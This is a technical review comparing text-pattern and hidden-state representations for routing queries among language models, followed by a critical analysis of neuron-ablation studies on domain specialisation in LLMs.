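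RegexRoute uses an autoencoder for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features for a hidden state of 2,304 numbers. On average, about 116 are active on a token. The public website Neuronpedia has a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most. The last layer mainly prepares the model's next word, so its features may depend more on the text's wording than features from the middle layers would.

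### From 16,384 features to 128 patterns

The researchers ran Gemma on 20,035 documents, including web pages, mathematics, code and chat messages, none of them from the routing benchmarks. They added up each feature's activity over each document and grouped features whose totals were correlated. This produced 128 families of 31 to 439 features each.

For each family, Claude Opus 5 received the features' descriptions and some of the tokens that activate them, and wrote three regular expressions (patterns that match text). The instructions allowed the expressions to match punctuation, digits, capital letters, layout and programming-language keywords, but not ordinary English content words such as "tenant" or "patient".

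The researchers then compared each pattern's count in a document with the number of times the family's features were active there. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of document pairs that both counts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, corrected for ties. Suppose three documents contain 2, 5 and 9 digits, and the family's features are active 10, 40 and 30 times in them. The two counts rank two pairs in the same order and one in opposite orders, so the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Given the scores, Claude wrote three more patterns, and the researchers kept the best of the six.

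One of the patterns is `\d`, which matches any digit. Its count is 2 for "Is 91 prime?" and 0 for "Can a tenant withhold rent?", so it measures the presence of digits, which a probe might mistake for mathematics. Another pattern counts lines of at most 45 characters, and several count LaTeX commands. The final set has fewer than 120 different patterns because the digit pattern appears three times and the simplest pattern for capitalised words appears five times.

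The routing head, which turns the 128 numbers into a choice of model, is a collection of decision trees called Extra-Trees. A tree might first test whether a query has more than five digits and then whether it has any LaTeX commands. It then predicts each model's score from the training queries that took the same path through the tree. The router averages the trees' predictions for each model and picks the model with the highest average.

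### Patterns against neural encoders

The routers choose among 9 to 112 models, depending on the benchmark. All routers below use the same type of head, and the values are routing accuracies in percent.

| Representation | EmbedLLM | NineBy30k | R2Bench | CARROT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 60.73 | 67.34 | 81.10 | 84.82 | 73.50 |
| Best sentence encoder (GTE-base) | 64.37 | 67.63 | 81.77 | 86.60 | 75.09 |
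| Word and character counts (TF-IDF) | 65.60 | 68.23 | 81.99 | 86.99 | 75.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B hidden states | **67.77** | 68.13 | **82.70** | 87.02 | 76.41 |
| 32 patterns | 66.63 | 68.50 | 82.15 | 86.96 | 76.06 |
| 128 patterns | 67.37 | **69.01** | 82.16 | **87.18** | **76.43** |

The 128 patterns score 0.88 points higher than Llama on NineBy30k and 0.54 points lower on R2Bench, but both differences could be sampling error. The four benchmarks are not fully independent, because CARROT's query pool includes every R2Bench query.

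Before giving the queries to any router, the researchers removed the standard wording that benchmarks put around their questions. In EmbedLLM, for example, every MMLU question begins with a sentence that names its subject, so a router could identify the domain without using the question itself. They also put every EmbedLLM question on a single line, since line breaks alone can reveal the source.

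The patterns still separate the source datasets well. For each test query, the researchers found the 20 other queries that the trees treated most similarly. With the patterns, 68.2 percent of these came from the same dataset as the test query, compared with 68.1 percent for hidden states from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 17.6 percent for random pairs. Text patterns can separate the datasets because their queries look different. For example, competition mathematics has many LaTeX symbols, and questions about stories have long stretches of prose. Much of the information the router uses is probably a query's resemblance to known datasets.

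### How closely the patterns follow the activations

On 6,641 documents not used to write or choose the patterns, the average rank correlation between a pattern and its family was 0.47. If there were no ties, this would mean that the two put about 74 percent of document pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated counts. The patterns are therefore rough substitutes for the activations.

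Even the 0.47 result may overstate how well the text patterns work, because 124 of the 128 patterns are plain counts, and long documents tend to have more digits, more capital letters and more active features. The researchers cut documents off at 512 tokens, but many chat messages are shorter, and the analysis doesn't correct for the remaining differences in length.

To see whether the autoencoder helped, they also had Claude write patterns without any information about the features.

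| How Claude wrote the patterns | Rank correlation (128 patterns) | Accuracy, 32 patterns | Accuracy, 128 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the autoencoder | 0.285 | 74.68 | 75.67 |
| With feature descriptions, no feedback | 0.387 | 75.68 | 76.16 |
| With descriptions and feedback | 0.471 | 76.06 | 76.43 |

The patterns written without the autoencoder beat the best single model by 2.17 points, about three quarters of the full method's 2.93-point gain. They do about as well as TF-IDF. A language model's general knowledge of how texts differ is evidently enough for most of the gain.

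Feedback adds only 0.27 points with 128 patterns, and other choices in the pipeline matter about as much. The researchers built 16 sets of 128 or more patterns using four ways of grouping the features. Accuracy ranged from 76.03 to 76.43 percent and averaged 76.23, and the headline result is from the best set. But sets based on autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.44 and 76.37, so the near tie with hidden states doesn't depend on one unusually good set. Using up to 1,024 patterns didn't improve accuracy further.

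### Larger encoders and different routing heads

If activations helped a router because they captured a deeper understanding of the query, larger models should make better encoders. The researchers tested seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and average routing accuracy stayed between 76.31 and 76.52 percent. The text patterns scored 76.41 percent in the same test. All scores are averages over five training runs.

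The researchers propose that small models already represent the surface features a router needs. They trained probes to recover the 128 pattern counts from each model's hidden states. A small neural network probe explained 0.82 of the variance for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest, while a linear probe explained 0.61 and 0.75. The probes were trained only to recover surface features, so their results can't show what else the larger models represent. The TF-IDF results also complicate the explanation. A linear probe recovers the patterns better from TF-IDF (0.88) than from any of the neural encoders, yet routing with TF-IDF is less accurate than routing with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

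The routing head may be part of the reason. Each split in a tree uses one number, which suits patterns because each count is meaningful by itself. A single coordinate of a hidden state usually isn't, and useful information may lie in combinations of many coordinates. When the researchers replaced the trees with a nearest-neighbour router, the patterns fell to 75.01 percent and Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 76.04 percent. They did not try a linear or neural-network head, and they tested the larger Qwen models only with trees.

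### Rewording and speed

Patterns that depend on punctuation and capital letters might fail when a user words the same question differently. To test this, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite every test query in four ways.

| Test queries | 128 patterns | Qwen2.5-0.5B hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.43 | 76.33 |
| Misspelled | 76.43 | 75.80 |
| With synonyms | 75.74 | 75.28 |
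| With restructured sentences | 75.41 | 75.71 |
| Paraphrased | 74.92 | 75.18 |
| Average of the four rewrites | 75.62 | 75.49 |

The patterns have a slightly higher average because they do better on misspellings and synonyms, which leave most capitals, digits and symbols in place. Hidden states do better on the two rewrites that change sentence form. Paraphrasing cuts the patterns' lead over the best single model from 2.93 to 1.42 points.

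These scores assume that every model would have answered the reworded question as well as the original. The rewrites had to keep all facts and answer options, so most numbers and formulas stayed in the text. No rewrite added a function header to a mathematics problem, which would directly change the counts of brackets and programming keywords.

The patterns are usually much faster than Qwen2.5-0.5B. They take a median of 2.2 milliseconds to choose a model on a CPU, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for Qwen on a GPU. But long queries take longer to search, and the slowest 1 percent take at least 37 milliseconds, compared with 26 for Qwen. Using 32 patterns reduces the 37 milliseconds to 12.

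### Queries grouped by language instead of topic

Surface features can also dominate in routers that read hidden states. In a study from an EACL student workshop, Pichlmeier and colleagues varied only how a router turns a query into a vector. Four of their seven datasets consist of multiple-choice questions in Korean, Chinese or English, and two of those four datasets are medical. The other three contain general questions in English, questions about car manuals, and requests in 42 languages that call for a software function, such as a weather lookup.

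The researchers computed a vector for each query in four ways. Three combined the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, using plain averaging, averaging weighted by the model's attention, or a trained method called funnel pooling. The fourth used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate text encoder. They reduced each vector to 256 numbers and sorted the queries into eight clusters. A language model labelled the queries by topic, matching the human labels on 82 of 100 English examples. A cluster's topic purity is the share of its queries on its most common topic.

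| Method | Clusters with only one language | Average topic purity |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5 of 8 | 0.593 |
| Attention-weighted averaging | 5 of 8 | 0.588 |
| Funnel pooling | 1 of 8 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1 of 8 | 0.656 |

(The purity figures give each cluster equal weight.) Clusters from plain averaging also tended to contain only one question format.

Funnel pooling reduces the hidden states to one vector in three steps. First, 64 trained units each take their own weighted average of the token vectors. Then 16 units do the same with those 64 results, and a final unit combines the 16. Training moves each question's vector toward the vector for its own answer and away from those for other answers. Requests for London's weather in English and Finnish need the same function call, so training brings their vectors closer together.

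Plain averaging split the function requests into English and other languages, while funnel pooling split them by purpose. One of the funnel pooling clusters, for travel, included 15 languages and had a purity of 0.90. But funnel pooling made the medical clusters less pure. Averaging had put Chinese and English medical questions in separate clusters with purities of 0.99 and 0.97, while the two medical clusters from funnel pooling had purities of 0.67 and 0.54.

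The better grouping did not raise accuracy, perhaps because routing could help only a little here. A single add-on trained on all seven datasets scored 0.63, only 0.02 to 0.04 below the routed versions, although it received no more training than any one of their eight add-ons. Funnel pooling uses about 300 million extra parameters and adds roughly 3 milliseconds to prefill.

Funnel pooling uses the same frozen hidden states as averaging, so those states already contained information about topic. The clusters show the largest differences between queries, but smaller differences can still be useful to a router trained to detect them.

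### Why the NVIDIA router beats text embeddings

RegexRoute's results seem to conflict with those of Varshney and colleagues, whose hidden-state router ranked questions by likely success much better than routers based on text embeddings. The two sets of tests differ in several ways:

| | RegexRoute | NVIDIA router |
|---|---|---|
| Source of hidden states | Models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and up to 72 billion in the scaling test | Models of 20 to 122 billion parameters |
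| Routing head | Decision trees | Neural networks trained on all models jointly |
| Measure | Routing accuracy | AUC, routing accuracy and cost |
| Models to choose from | 9 to 112 | 9 to 20 |
| Benchmark wording around questions | Removed | No removal described |

Distinguishing text embeddings from text patterns resolves part of the conflict. In RegexRoute's tests, hidden states also scored higher than sentence encoders, at 76.3 to 76.4 percent against 74.9 to 75.1 percent. Sentence encoders learn to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so they may lose the notation and layout that help a router, which text patterns keep. The gap between hidden states and sentence encoders is smaller with a nearest-neighbour head, so some of it comes from the tree-based head.

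Differences in what was measured explain more of the discrepancy. The NVIDIA router made large gains in AUC but much smaller ones in routing accuracy. RegexRoute reports no AUC, so hidden states may rank questions better than patterns do in its tests too.

The effect of the benchmark wording is harder to judge. A text encoder would also receive any such wording, but hidden states may make it easier to use, since Torti and colleagues found that hidden states separate answer formats more sharply than a text encoder does. Varshney and colleagues included readability scores, number density and similar features in the inputs to their text-based routers, but they don't report how well these features worked alone. Running the 128 patterns on NVIDIA's three pools with the same neural network would provide a direct comparison.

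### What equal accuracy leaves open

Text patterns route queries as well as hidden states do, which shows that surface features are enough for current benchmarks. Activations may still contain information that the patterns miss. For example, if one model is best at every question that contains a formula, whatever the subject, a router that detects only formulas will choose as well as one that also recognises the subject, so the two will score the same.

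Many choices besides the one between patterns and activations have little effect on routing accuracy. Lu and colleagues, from the same group at Rice, tested 21 routing methods with six encoders on RouterBench and the four benchmarks above. On RouterBench, the top 15 methods were within 0.23 points of one another. Even the best combinations of method and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. In a separate test with eight routers, combining larger encoders, fine-tuning and about thirteen times as much training data raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. They conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. If so, a representation could contain a lot of information about individual questions without improving routing accuracy.

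There is evidence that activations contain information that text patterns miss. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) used linear probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states to predict the length of each model's answer, which largely determines its cost. On LiveCodeBench, Omni-MATH and MMLU-Pro, routing with these probes cost 20 to 26 percent less for the same accuracy than routing with lengths predicted from features of the prompt. Routing also cost more when the probes used embeddings from a text-embedding model of the same size instead of hidden states. Each comparison was within a single dataset, so recognising the dataset could not have helped.

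The exception was BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that each have fixed instructions and an answer format. The wording of a query identifies its task, which largely determines the length of the answer, and routers using text embeddings did as well as those using probes. Routing benchmarks that combine many datasets resemble this case. But when Milios and Pal mixed their nine datasets, the router with the probes still spent 22 percent less than one that knew each query's dataset and assumed that dataset's median answer length.

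Savings in this study were also about the same with Qwen3 encoders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so the lack of improvement from larger encoders isn't peculiar to decision trees. The extra information did not help the router choose more accurate models either. At its most accurate setting, where cost no longer matters, the router was 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single model on seven of the nine datasets.

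## Removing a domain's neurons to see whether the model needs them

A router can work well with neurons that the language model hardly uses. Ablation studies test whether the model relies on a domain's neurons, and their results seem to conflict. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) disturbed the neurons that mattered most for one language task. This cut accuracy on other language tasks by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and on reasoning tasks by less than half a point. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found dedicated neurons for Chinese, Spanish, English and code, but not for academic subjects such as biomedicine, which are closer to the domains a router has to recognise.

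### What to compare a loss with

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran medical articles through versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B and ranked the neurons by average activation. Setting the top 1 percent to zero lowered medical benchmark scores by an average of 20 percent, and setting the top 5 percent to zero lowered them by 62.6 percent. These losses are relative, so a 20 percent loss would take a score from 75 to 60. The researchers conclude that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information.

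The study doesn't show that these neurons are specific to medicine, because it tested the damaged models only on medical benchmarks and reports no comparison with disabling random neurons. The neurons that are most active on medical articles may be just as active on tenancy contracts. Disabling all the active neurons reduced performance by 93 percent, but a model in that state would fail at almost any task.

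Suppose someone repeated the 1 percent experiment with a legal benchmark and a random control. Here are three results they might get, with invented losses in percent:

| Possible result | Medical loss | Legal loss | Medical loss with random neurons | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neurons specialise in medicine | 20 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| They matter for everything | 20 | 16 | 1 | 1.25 |
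| Any neurons would do | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The selectivity ratio is the loss in the neurons' own domain divided by the loss elsewhere, so the first row gives 20/2 = 10. The 20 percent loss that Tanwar and colleagues measured fits all three rows.

Removing random neurons can lower a model's accuracy. When Armstrong and colleagues set a random 2 percent of neurons to zero, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 37.3 to 29.3 percent on GSM8K, a relative loss of 21 percent. Mistral 7B fell from 40.7 to 34.0 percent, while Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 30.7 to 36.0 percent. With only 150 questions, changes of this size could be chance, but they show why a 20 percent loss from removing a domain's neurons should be compared with the effect of removing random ones.

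A random control isn't enough either. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, had one, and still can't say how specialised their neurons are. They studied six mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward block into dozens or hundreds of smaller blocks called experts. A built-in selector sends each token to a few of them. (The literature calls this selector a router too, but it chooses among parts of one model.) Zhou and colleagues scored each neuron by the total size of its contributions to a domain's texts:

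$$I_j = \lVert w_j\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\,a_{j,t})^2}$$

Here $a_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $w_j$ is its output vector, and $p_t$ is the weight the selector gives to the neuron's expert, which is zero if the token goes elsewhere. For each domain, they set the top 10 percent of neurons in every layer to zero and tested the model on that domain's benchmarks. They chose the neurons separately on free-text and multiple-choice material. For comparison, they removed a random 10 percent, and the 10 percent that mattered least across all domains. These are the scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in percent:

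| Benchmark | Original | Least important 10% removed | Random 10% removed | Domain's top 10% removed, chosen on free text | Domain's top 10% removed, chosen on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 96.3 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 0.0 | – |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 85.2 | 85.1 | 83.9 | 76.1 | 46.6 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 76.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 63.4 | 38.4 |

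Removing the code neurons reduced HumanEval scores to zero in all six models, while removing random neurons lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any benchmark. Targeted removal lowered scores more than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons, so the models need the targeted neurons for these tasks.

Zhou and colleagues report no tests of the models without code neurons on medicine or Chinese, so we can't compare the loss on code with the loss in other domains. A neuron can score highly for code because it contributes a lot to every text. When each domain's set was 6.25 percent of a layer, two domains shared on average 15 to 24 percent of their neurons, depending on the model. This rose to 22 to 31 percent when each set was 12.5 percent of a layer. The removed sets fall between these sizes, so removing the code neurons probably also removes roughly a quarter of the top neurons for medicine.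 The models may simply have lost the ability to write a coherent long answer.

The CMMLU scores raise a similar doubt. Removing neurons chosen on Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered the score on this multiple-choice exam by 39 points, but removing neurons chosen on Chinese free-text tasks lowered it by only 9. If the larger loss comes from neurons that help the model handle answer options, scores on English multiple-choice exams would fall too. Testing each altered model on all nine of the study's benchmarks would settle this.

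The four studies differ in most of their design choices:

| Study | Models | How it chose neurons | Share disabled | Random control | Other domains tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanwar and colleagues | Dense, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Average activation | 1%, 5%, all active | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Size of contribution | 10% | Yes | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Dense, 1.5 to 7 billion | Share of activity in one domain | 2% | Yes | Yes |
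| Han and colleagues | Dense, 24 to 123 billion | Estimated effect on the answer | 0.1% | No | Yes |

("Dense" models have ordinary feed-forward blocks without experts.)

### Grammar, arithmetic, objects and people

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in four groups, each modelled on a network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. For example, one prompt needs a verb after "The keys on the table" and the other after "The key on the table". Each neuron's attribution score is

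$$s_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,g_j$$

where $a_j$ and $a'_j$ are its activations at the last token of the two prompts. The gradient $g_j$ measures how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards the right answer. A neuron that takes the value 3 for "keys" and −1 for "key", with a gradient of 0.2, scores 0.8. A neuron that takes the same value for both scores zero, however active it is.

The researchers took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and disturbed them while the model did a different task. The table shows the average loss across six models, in percentage points.

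| Domain of the neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.46 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.01 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.14 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 1.99 | 4.0 |

The ratio exaggerates the contrast between domains when the loss elsewhere is tiny, so it's safer to look at the two losses themselves. Language has a ratio eleven times that of physical reasoning, but the difference between its two losses (19.9 points) is less than twice that of physical reasoning (11.9 points). If removing the language neurons had caused a loss of one point elsewhere instead of 0.46, their ratio would have been about 20.

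Formal reasoning also dominates the average losses of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them, because it supplies about two thirds of the within-domain task pairs. With the four domains weighted equally, the average losses are 19.1 and 2.4 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant.

The lack of a random control matters less here than it would for the medical study, because the neurons for other domains serve as a control of the same size. Those neurons are important, so removing a random 0.1 percent would probably have done even less damage.

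The researchers gave each neuron the value it would take on the other prompt in the pair, so a neuron that should indicate a plural indicated a singular. This misleads the model rather than just removing the neuron's information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misleading values lowered performance on language tasks by 19.6 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 8.5 and setting them to their average by 6.2. For formal reasoning, the losses were 32.9, 6.2 and 8.0 points. All three methods did more damage within a domain than outside it, but the model evidently needs these neurons much less than the 20.4-point figure suggests.

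The "language" neurons may also be less general than their label suggests. Five of the eight language tasks depend on telling singular from plural, so many of the neurons may deal with grammatical number and little else. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template of two worked examples followed by a new scene, so neurons that help the model use that template would look like physics neurons.

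Han and colleagues respond to such objections in two ways. They repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a small, old model that handles the grammar tasks but fails the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning, so the prompts alone don't produce the pattern in every model. They also grouped the tasks by how similar a sentence encoder rated their prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match to the four domains, this grouping scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by shared neurons.

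These checks make shared vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the whole result. They do less to rule out templates, because a capable model can learn from worked examples in the prompt in ways that GPT-2 can't. Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples, so comparing how much removing the physics neurons hurt performance on those three and on the other six would help test whether templates matter.

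### Neurons for Chinese but not for biology

Armstrong and colleagues asked when a domain gets its own neurons. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation in four domains and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron that averages 6 on Chinese and 1 on each of English, Spanish and code has a share of 6/9, or 0.67, for Chinese. An even split would give each domain 0.25, and the researchers call a neuron strongly selective if its share for one domain is above 0.60.

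With those four domains, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons passed this threshold, depending on the model. The researchers then divided exam questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. With these groups, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed. Yet a linear probe could identify the subject from the activations with more than 85 percent accuracy, hence the description "decodable but not detachable".

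Setting the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share for one language (or code) to zero raised the model's loss on that material by 1.8 to 3.4 nats more than zeroing random neurons did. This extra loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of 6 in the smallest model and 29 in the largest. The average effect on the other three domains was close to zero. In two of the three models it was slightly negative, meaning that zeroing the targeted neurons did less damage to those domains than zeroing random ones. The paper's selectivity ratios of up to 595 come from dividing by these tiny averages.

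Disabling a subject's neurons seems to hurt that subject more than others, although the paper calls the damage flat. Compared with disabling random neurons, it lowered average accuracy by a further 0.121 to 0.181 on that subject and 0.031 to 0.076 on other subjects. These values are presumably fractions, which would make the losses 12 to 18 and 3 to 8 percentage points. Disabling the elementary science set harmed every subject, but that would raise both averages about equally, so it would not explain the gap. The ratio reached 2.4 at most, so "weakly selective" seems a fairer description than "flat".

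According to the subtitle, the granularity of training data determines whether a domain gets dedicated neurons. The idea is that Chinese text contains mostly Chinese tokens, so training on it repeatedly adjusts one subset of the weights and leaves the rest alone. Biology and physics texts are both in English and share much of their academic vocabulary, so training on them adjusts the same weights. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't train any models. They divided text by language and by subject, and tested finished models whose training data they could only guess at. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same subjects, one on ordinary English and the other on text in which each subject has its own separate vocabulary.

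The two comparisons also used different measures. For languages, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the next token. For subjects, they measured whether it chose the right letter in a multiple-choice question. The Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers, where the model prepares its next word, so disabling them may mainly stop it from writing in those languages. Answering with a letter requires no biomedical vocabulary, so a multiple-choice test would miss similar damage to the model's ability to write about biomedicine. Measuring next-token loss on legal and biomedical text would make the comparison fair.

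The lack of overlap between the sets does not prove much either, because the scoring method almost guarantees it. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for Chinese rules out a high share for Spanish. Any two language sets had less than 0.3 percent of their combined neurons in common. The subject sets also barely overlapped, apart from biomedicine and elementary science.

Disabling the code neurons cut scores on GSM8K by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random ones, even though GSM8K consists of math word problems in English. Disabling the English neurons lowered scores by 13 points in Llama but made little difference in the other two models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. A simpler explanation may be that some of these neurons respond to digits and arithmetic symbols. Mathematics was not among the four domains, so a neuron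 for digits would probably get its highest share from code. In either case, a task can depend on neurons outside the domain that someone has assigned to it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their neurons. Consider three invented neurons and four domains:

| Neuron | Average size on law | Average size on each other domain | Share for law | Method likely to select it |
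|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.27 | Size |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.77 | Share |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | Attribution |

Neuron A is very active everywhere, so disabling it would probably harm every domain. Tanwar and colleagues would select it, as would Zhou and colleagues if its output vector is long enough. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest overall activity to avoid such widespread harm. Their method would select neuron B, which is active almost only on law but may be too weak to matter.

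Neuron C takes the value +2 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". Its magnitude is the same in every domain, so measuring each domain's share of its activity can't reveal its role. But swapping a "yes" prompt for a "no" prompt changes its value by 4, so its attribution score will be high if the answer depends on it. Some neurons may therefore matter more for biomedical answers even if no neuron's activity is concentrated on biomedicine. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find different neurons than their method did.

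The number of neurons disturbed also affects how selective the damage is. When Han and colleagues disturbed 0.05 percent of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 15.0 points within the domain and 1.2 elsewhere, a ratio of 12.9. With 5 percent, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. The highest ratio Armstrong and colleagues found for subjects, using 2 percent, was close to this. Removing 10 percent, as Zhou and colleagues did, might be less selective still.

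"Domain" also means different things in these studies. Han and colleagues grouped tasks by cognitive skill, and their results don't imply that law and medicine have separate neurons. A question about withholding rent and one about drug doses may require similar reading and reasoning and differ mainly in the facts. The two studies agree where they can be compared directly. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code share many neurons, and Armstrong and colleagues found that code neurons matter for arithmetic.

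Some conflict remains. Quantitative questions should depend more on formal reasoning than humanities questions do, so they should show clearer separation than Armstrong and colleagues found. Their models may have been too small, since the smallest solves only 31 percent of GSM8K and the GPT-2 result suggests that neurons for reasoning separate only in models that can reason. A good test would be to write paired legal and biomedical questions and run both scoring methods on the same large model.

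Mixture-of-experts models may separate domains more than dense models do. A neuron contributes only when the selector chooses its expert, and the selector tends to choose different experts for different domains. At the 6.25 percent setting, Zhou and colleagues found that two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons, 43 to 51 percentage points more than samples from different domains. When they corrected for how often each expert was used, the gap fell to 27 to 40 points, so the selector explains only part of the separation.

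Vocabulary doesn't explain the rest. When the researchers repeated the original comparison using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every set of texts, the gap was still 37 to 43 points. The same tokens evidently activate different neurons depending on the surrounding text.

The source of the text may explain more. Both samples from a domain came from the same datasets and had the same format. When Zhou and colleagues compared free-text and multiple-choice material on the same subject, the two sets of neurons shared only about 35 percent of their members, averaged over four set sizes. Comparing only material of the same format still left a gap of at least 40 points between same-domain and cross-domain overlap. Format therefore can't explain the whole gap, but the peculiarities of each dataset could. None of the four studies applied one scoring method to both a dense and a mixture-of-experts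 model, so the effect of the architecture is uncertain.

### Needing a neuron and storing knowledge in it

Suppose an ideal experiment did find neurons whose removal cut accuracy on legal exams to chance and left every other benchmark unchanged. The model would need those neurons for legal exams, but they might not store any legal knowledge. They could detect that a question is about law and send a signal that other parts of the model need to recall the relevant rule. They could also pass on a fact that an earlier layer had retrieved, or help convert the answer into a multiple-choice letter.

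A change in score does not always reflect a change in knowledge. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 14.6 percent on PubMedQA, whose answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", because it answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. Removing its top neurons for multiple-choice medicine raised the score to 46.4 percent. The score rose because the model stopped answering "maybe", not because it gained medical knowledge. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 55.2 percent. Removing neurons can likewise lower a medical score without deleting any medical knowledge.

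Many of the tasks Han and colleagues used require few stored facts. Choosing between "is" and "are" or adding 86 and 15 mostly requires following a procedure, so the neurons they found are more likely to carry out a skill than to store knowledge of a subject.

A benchmark score alone can't show whether the removed neurons stored the model's legal knowledge. One could test the model without those neurons on the same legal rule in several ways, such as having it complete a sentence, choose between two statements, or answer in another language. If it chose the wrong statement but completed the sentence correctly, the rule would still be somewhere in its weights. One could also retrain the model briefly on questions about other legal rules. If its answers about the first rule recovered, removing the neurons had probably blocked access to the knowledge without deleting it.

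The opposite mistake is possible too, since a harmless ablation may only mean that the model stores the same rule elsewhere as well.

Activations can also stay much the same while a model's knowledge or skill changes. Tanwar and colleagues compared medical versions of three model families with the original models. Medical fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on ten medical tests from 75.2 to 80.2 percent, yet largely the same neurons were active on medical text before and after. They counted a neuron as active if its gate value was above zero, so activation strengths may have changed more. But a list of active neurons would hardly show that the model had improved.

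### Useful to a router but not to the model

A router needs neurons whose values differ between the categories it has to separate, but the model may not need those neurons. For example, a neuron could respond to the word "tenant" and add a vector to the hidden state that no later layer uses. Disabling that neuron would not change the model's output, even though its value would help a router recognise questions about housing.

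A router can recognise a query's subject even if no neurons are devoted to that subject. In the models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, 99 percent of neurons had a share of at most 0.388 for any one subject, and many presumably had only a slight preference. A probe can add up these slight preferences, as it can with random neurons. Disabling 2 percent of the neurons leaves most of the preferences in place.

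Conversely, the model can depend on a neuron that is useless for routing. Neuron C in the table above determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no", but if both answers are equally common in law and mathematics, its values have the same distribution in both domains. A method that selects neurons by their effect on the answer could therefore give a router poor features. DFAMS partly avoids this problem by using the name of a knowledge base as the answer when it scores neurons, so a neuron that affects the answer should also help distinguish the knowledge bases.

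Disabling DFAMS's selected neurons would show whether the model relies on them when it names a knowledge base. It would not change their routing advantage over random neurons, because the router uses the activations, not the model's answer.
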